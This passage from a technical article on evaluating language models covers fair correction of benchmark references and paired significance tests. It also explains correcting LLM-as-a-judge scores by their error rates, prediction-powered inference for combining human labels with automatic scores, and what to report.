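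Philippov and colleagues discuss this problem and give good evidence that it doesn't explain the whole result. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, also gained far more than the specialised systems did, and it led GPT-5.5 on the reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark. The advantage of recent language models over the older systems is therefore solid, but GPT-5.5's first place is uncertain. Instead of having people check the unflagged items, the team counted how often other model families disputed the labels. All five families disputed 16 of the 4,554 labels and at least four disputed 51, while GPT-5.5's lead over Claude is only about 19 items.

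A team can also bias its corrections by adding accepted answers without removing wrong ones. In Guo's study, adding the new labels to the old ones raised the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels, on the 87% of images where they were available, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%. Most of the apparent improvement came from still crediting answers that named objects not in the picture.

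### How to correct references fairly

A team comparing two models can avoid most of this bias by reviewing every question on which they gave different answers, whichever model matched the reference. If both gave the same answer, correcting the reference changes both scores equally and can't affect the gap. In the example above, the team would review the 16 questions that only one model got right, along with any questions with sound references on which the models differ. This correctly leaves A and B tied. Two strong models will usually agree on most questions, so the work is manageable.

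To learn how accurate the models are, not just which is better, the team should also review a random sample of the questions on which the models agree. Questions that haven't been flagged can still be faulty. Jin and Zhu's model-based checker missed 35 of the 263 faulty BIRD questions. Only an earlier human audit and a search for recurring mistakes caught those 35.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model flagged the question or which candidate answer is the current reference. Philippov and colleagues hid both, but their software highlighted the senses that came from the old labels and the flagging models. Although they told reviewers not to treat the highlights as hints, the highlights may still have influenced some choices. It is safer to let reviewers research the question first, then show them all the candidate answers in random order. Reviewers also need options for "more than one answer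 is right" and "the question can't be answered". Otherwise, they will have to choose a single reference for a flawed question.

Each corrected set should have its own version number and a record of what changed and why, especially if the team keeps revising labels as new evidence arrives, as in DeepFact. Publishing scores under both the old and new references lets readers see how much the systems' ranking depends on the corrections. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend reporting how far each score and the gap between systems move when one defensible reference replaces another. In their data, the gap moved by 2.9 points, more than A's original lead.

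Finally, the team should rescore every model on the same version with the same grader. Saved answers are enough if only the references changed, but every model has to answer a question again if its wording changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.9 points when Haas and colleagues added numerical ranges, so comparing its new score with another model's old one would have treated a gain that came entirely from the marking as an improvement in the model.

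## Estimating which model is more accurate from human labels and scores together

Even with sound references and careful annotators, a team usually has human verdicts on only a small share of the answers but automatic scores for all of them. Estimates from the human verdicts are more trustworthy but have a wide margin of error, while estimates from the scores have a narrow one but may be biased.

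In the earlier invented example of terse model A and verbose model B, suppose the benchmark has 2,000 questions. The team draws 200 at random, and annotators judge both models' answers to each.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 112 | 20 | 132 |
| A wrong | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The annotators accept 66% of A's answers and 73% of B's, so B leads by seven points. On the other 1,800 questions, the automatic score is 0.611 for A and 0.452 for B, so A leads by about 16 points.

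### The gap in the human labels

Both models answered the same questions, so the team should compare them question by question. It records +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy:

gap = (34 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.07

variance of the differences = 54 ÷ 200 − 0.07² = 0.2651

standard error = √(0.2651 ÷ 200) = 0.036

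The 95% confidence interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.001 to 0.141. It just includes zero, so the labels alone don't quite establish that B is better.

McNemar's test gives the same result in another form. It leaves out the 146 questions on which the models did equally well and checks whether the other 54 split evenly, as they should on average if the models are equally accurate. The test statistic is (34 − 20)² ÷ 54 = 3.63, so the p-value is about 0.06. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The exact version of the test, which treats the 54 questions as coin tosses, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

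Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the paired calculation removes this shared variation. A common mistake is to calculate a standard error for each model separately and combine the two as if the models had answered different questions. Here that would give a standard error of 0.046, which is too large. If the models had answered different questions, the team would need about 1.6 times as many questions per model for the same precision.

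A p-value of 0.06 is also not evidence that the models are equally good, because the interval includes a 14-point lead for B and excludes all but a tiny lead for A.

### How many questions to label

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. If B's true lead is seven points, a test with 200 questions has a power of slightly under 50%, so the team started with about an even chance of an inconclusive result.

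For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 is the margin needed for four samples in five to clear that threshold. The number of questions is therefore:

n = 2.8² × variance ÷ gap² = 7.84 × 0.2651 ÷ 0.07² = 424

The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap and on how often only one model is right.

| True gap | Questions needed if only one model is right on 10% | Questions needed if only one model is right on 27% |
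|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 152 | 424 |
| 5 points | 306 | 839 |
| 3 points | 863 | 2,344 |
| 2 points | 1,952 | 5,284 |

A team should plan to collect enough labels to detect the smallest accuracy gap that would change its decision. Basing the plan on the gap seen in a small pilot is risky, because that gap may be much larger than the true one. The team also should not keep adding labels until the p-value drops below 0.05, since each extra check is another chance of a false positive.

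The same arithmetic applies to the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, in which few-shot InstructGPT led FiD-KD by eight of 301 questions. The published totals don't show how many questions the two split on, meaning that only one of them was right. McNemar's statistic is 8² divided by that number, so it reaches the 5% threshold of 3.84 only if they split on 16 questions or fewer. Two systems that work so differently probably split on far more. If they split on 27%, as A and B do, the interval for InstructGPT's lead runs from about −3 to +9 points. Confirming a lead of this size would then take about 3,000 of the test set's 3,610 questions.

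The evidence for InstructGPT's lead over DPR is much stronger. InstructGPT led by 51 questions, and the two systems gave 197 wrong answers in total. Even if they never failed on the same question, the statistic would be 51² ÷ 197 = 13.2, for a p-value of about 0.0003. The difference remains significant after correcting for testing all 66 pairs of systems. Without such a correction, a team that tested 66 pairs of equally good systems would expect about three false positives.

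### Correcting a score by its error rates

Labelling 424 questions may cost too much, so it is natural to look for help from the scores. The earlier formula gives a model's expected score from its true accuracy and the score's error rates. Solving it for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

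accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J. Suppose for now that the team knows the error rates exactly. The score's sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, and its specificity is 0.95 for both.

A: (0.611 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.561 ÷ 0.85 = 0.66

B: (0.452 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.402 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73

The correction recovers both accuracies and puts B ahead. In practice, though, the team has to estimate the error rates from its labelled answers, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in them. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues give a variance that allows for this:

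variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + t² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the score, n the number of scored answers, t the estimated accuracy, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The labelled sample contains m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones. With 200 labelled questions, the standard error of the corrected score is 0.027 for A and 0.060 for B. Using the human labels alone, the standard errors are 0.034 and 0.031, so for B the corrected score has about twice the standard error of the labels alone.

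This is partly because J is only 0.55 for B. The formula also uses the labels only to estimate error rates, so it leaves out the direct evidence that annotators accepted 146 of B's 200 answers.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction beats a plain human estimate that uses the same number of labels, assuming an unlimited supply of scored answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help, and at that level it helps only for models that get about half their answers right. At 90%, it helps for models with accuracies between 17% and 83%.

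None of the seven graders tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Predicting which answer a person will prefer is probably harder than matching a short answer to a reference, so the correction should help more often with the better reference-based graders described earlier.

The correction has the advantage of remaining valid when the labelled answers contain a different share of correct answers from the benchmark, as they might if the labels came from an older test or if the team deliberately included extra wrong answers. But the error rates must be the same in both sets. They may not be, since string matching understated accuracy more on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for every system Wang and colleagues tested.

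### Why two models should not share a correction

Labelling answers from every new model is expensive, so a team may want to estimate the error rates once and apply them to all models. If it uses the average sensitivity of 0.75 for both A and B, J is 0.70.

A: 0.561 ÷ 0.70 = 0.80

B: 0.402 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57

| | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.66 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Raw score | 0.611 | 0.452 | −0.16 |
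| Corrected with each model's own rates | 0.66 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Corrected with shared rates | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.23 |

The shared correction makes the error worse. Rearranging the earlier formula for two models with equal error rates shows why:

corrected gap = gap in score ÷ J

As long as J is positive, a shared correction can widen the gap in the raw score but cannot change which model leads, so it cannot help investigate a suspected ranking reversal.

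This has happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. The graders read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler estimated the corrections on a random third of the questions and tested them on the rest. The shared correction applied the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

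On the biology test questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which the next part explains.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw score | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
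| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made Qwen's false lead 2.6 times as large under Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large under Gemma 4 31B, with intervals far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

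Prediction-powered inference found the right winner but greatly overstated its lead. The published error rates suggest that most of the overstatement came from an unlucky draw of labelled questions, which a weak score can do little to correct. The rates fit 193 correct answers from Gemma and 163 from Qwen on the 239 labelled questions, a lead of 12.6 points. This explanation is simpler than Fiedler's, who takes the overstatement as a sign that no method is safe with such poor graders.

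These graders were much worse than a good model that can see a reference answer. The study therefore shows how badly a shared correction can fail, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary short-answer grading.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and the difference in J between the models, each with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing. Both checks gave clear warnings in biology, where the difference under Mistral Large was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

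The second check can miss serious problems, as it did in Fiedler's own results. On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a higher sensitivity for Gemma than for Qwen (71% against 65%) but a much lower specificity (64% against 80%). These differences partly offset each other in J, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2 points. In mathematics, the difference in J also looked harmless, but the interval for the difference in sensitivity alone excluded zero, and the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence when the two were almost tied. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

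### Adjusting the human gap with the scores

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels and the scores differently. It starts from the gap in the human labels and uses the scores only to adjust for the luck of which questions the team happened to label. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a version for comparing two systems on the same items:

estimate = human gap on labelled questions + w × (score gap on the rest − score gap on labelled questions)

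The weight w determines how strongly the scores adjust the estimate. If w is 0, the estimate is the human gap alone. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, and the best weight is the one that makes the variance smallest:

w = correlation × (SD of human differences ÷ SD of score differences) ÷ (1 + labelled ÷ unlabelled)

SD is the standard deviation, and the correlation is between the human and score differences on the labelled questions. In the example, the human differences have an SD of 0.515, the score differences have an SD of 0.64, and their correlation is 0.57. B scores 0.18 lower than A on the 200 labelled questions and 0.16 lower on the other 1,800.

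w = 0.57 × (0.515 ÷ 0.64) ÷ (1 + 200 ÷ 1,800) = 0.41

estimate = 0.07 + 0.41 × (−0.16 − (−0.18)) = 0.078

The variance is that of the human gap, reduced according to how well the score differences track the human ones:

variance = 0.2651 ÷ 200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.57²) = 0.00094

The 0.9 is the unlabelled share of the questions. The standard error falls from 0.036 to 0.031, and the 95% interval, 0.018 to 0.138, now excludes zero. The score therefore helped to show that B is better, even though it ranks the two models wrongly.

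This works because the score's bias against B lowers the score gap by about the same amount on the labelled questions as on the rest, so the bias cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.02 suggests that the labelled questions were, by chance, slightly less favourable to B than the rest, so the method raises B's lead by 0.008.

The larger benefit is the smaller standard error. The score is biased against B on average, but B's score relative to A's still tends to be higher on questions that only B gets right than on questions that only A gets right. The scores therefore explain some of the variation between questions, and the team has them for all 2,000. If the average score gap had been the same on the labelled questions as on all 2,000, B's lead would have stayed at 0.07, but its interval would still have excluded zero.

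The table compares the standard errors of the three methods on the example.

| | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction, separate rates | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| B's accuracy | 0.031 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| B's lead | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.031 |

This ordering also holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, they also prove that the version of prediction-powered inference with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

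The method requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of the benchmark, or to be weighted to correct for unequal sampling. Each model also needs its own labels. Fiedler shows that using another model's labels turns the method into the shared Rogan–Gladen correction, with all its faults. A team meets this requirement if its annotators judge both models' answers to the same questions.

The usual significance test is less reliable with small samples, because the team estimates the weight and the variance from the same few labels. In simulations with 20 labelled items and no true difference, Gao and colleagues found that this test reported a significant difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate for a permutation test stayed close to 5%. The permutation test first centres the score differences on zero. For each question, it then randomly keeps or reverses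 the signs of the human and score differences together, and recalculates the weight and the estimate from the results. It repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the recalculated estimate is at least as large as the real one.

### How many labels a score can save

In the example, people would have to label 283 questions without the scores to match the precision of 200 labels combined with the scores, so the scores save 29% of the labelling. When the unlabelled set is large, the fraction saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and score differences. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves only about 9%, while a correlation of 0.71 saves about half.

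Savings in published studies have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), an earlier form of the method reduced labelling costs by only 7–13% on summaries and open-ended answers. Automatic scores were poor at the time. On questions from MS MARCO, a benchmark of web searches, 56% of all distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. For one system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgements was only 0.31.

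Chaganty and colleagues also show that inconsistent annotators limit the saving. For estimating one system's accuracy, with plenty of unlabelled answers:

share of labels saved = correlation² ÷ (1 + noise)

Correlation here means the correlation between the automatic score and the average verdict that many annotators would give. Noise is the variance between annotators judging the same answer, divided by the variance of those average verdicts across answers. On MS MARCO this noise was 0.95, so a score with a correlation of 0.31 would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 5%, and even a perfect score would reduce it by only 51%. Clearer rules for annotators can reduce the noise and so make the same score more useful.

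Gao and colleagues tested newer measures on machine translation. On five of their six datasets, the best measure would have saved 9% to 19% of the labels. BLEU would have saved less than 2% on four datasets. Graders should be able to do better on factual answers, because translation quality is a matter of degree. If a grader had 95% sensitivity and specificity for both A and B, and its errors on the two models were independent, it would save about 62% of the labels in the example.

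How well a score ranks systems is a poor guide to how much labelling it will save. On English-to-German translations from 2022, the score that agreed best with people's ranking of systems, by Kendall's tau, came tenth for labels saved, and the score that saved the most labels tied for eighth by tau. A team should instead use its own labelled questions to calculate how closely the differences between the two models' scores correlate with the differences between their human labels.

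The savings in human labels are also limited when the model being tested is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader can save at most about half of the labels if its verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers.

For example, suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a grader is right about 980 of the answers. The grader would save the most labels if all 20 of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers. It would then reject all 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, so half of its rejections would be wrong, and its squared correlation with the truth would be 0.49.

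A grader with a reference answer can exceed this limit, since checking an answer against a good reference is usually easier than answering the question. But as models approach 100% on a benchmark, even a grader with a reference may be wrong more often than the models are.

### What the interval leaves out

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators are too lenient towards B's confident style, prediction-powered inference will estimate the accuracy gap more precisely, but the estimate will still be biased in B's favour. The method uses the human labels to correct the score's bias, and it has no better labels to correct the annotators' bias.

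A few annotator mistakes could account for B's whole lead in the example, which is 14 answers. If annotators wrongly accepted 14 more answers from B than from A, the models are equally accurate on the labelled questions. Fourteen is about one in ten of the B answers they accepted, which is well within the error rates in the studies of annotators described earlier. The interval would still run from 0.018 to 0.138, which excludes zero.

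If an expert has rechecked a random subsample of the questions, the team can correct the annotators with the same formula, using the expert's verdicts in place of the human labels and the annotators' verdicts in place of the score. The interval will be wider because the expert has judged fewer answers, but it will account for any bias the expert can detect.

### What to report

The team should choose its main method before seeing the results. In the example, the interval from the labels alone includes zero and the combined interval doesn't, so a team that decided afterwards could pick whichever conclusion it preferred. A reader needs the following to check the comparison, much of it from Fiedler's reporting guidance:

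- The number of questions, how the team drew the labelled ones, and whether annotators judged both models' answers to each.
- All four counts from the labelled sample, including how often only one model was right. Two accuracy figures are not enough to calculate the standard error of the gap.
- The gap from the human labels alone and from the combined method, each with its interval, along with the weight and the correlation.
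- The score's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and whether any correction used shared rates.
- What the intervals cover. They usually allow for the choice of questions. They may leave out mistakes by annotators and differences between repeated runs of a grader or model.

For the invented example, the report could read:

> Annotators judged both models' answers to 200 questions drawn at random from 2,000. Both models were correct on 112, only A on 20, only B on 34, and neither on 34. On these labels alone, B leads by 7.0 points (95% interval −0.1 to 14.1). Our main analysis, chosen in advance, combines the labels with automatic scores on the other 1,800 questions, and B leads by 7.8 points (1.8 to 13.8). The automatic scores had a weight of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.57 with the labels. A leads by 16 points on the raw automatic score for the unlabelled questions,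 but the scorer accepts about 90% of A's correct answers and only about 60% of B's. The intervals account for the random choice of questions but not for annotators' mistakes.
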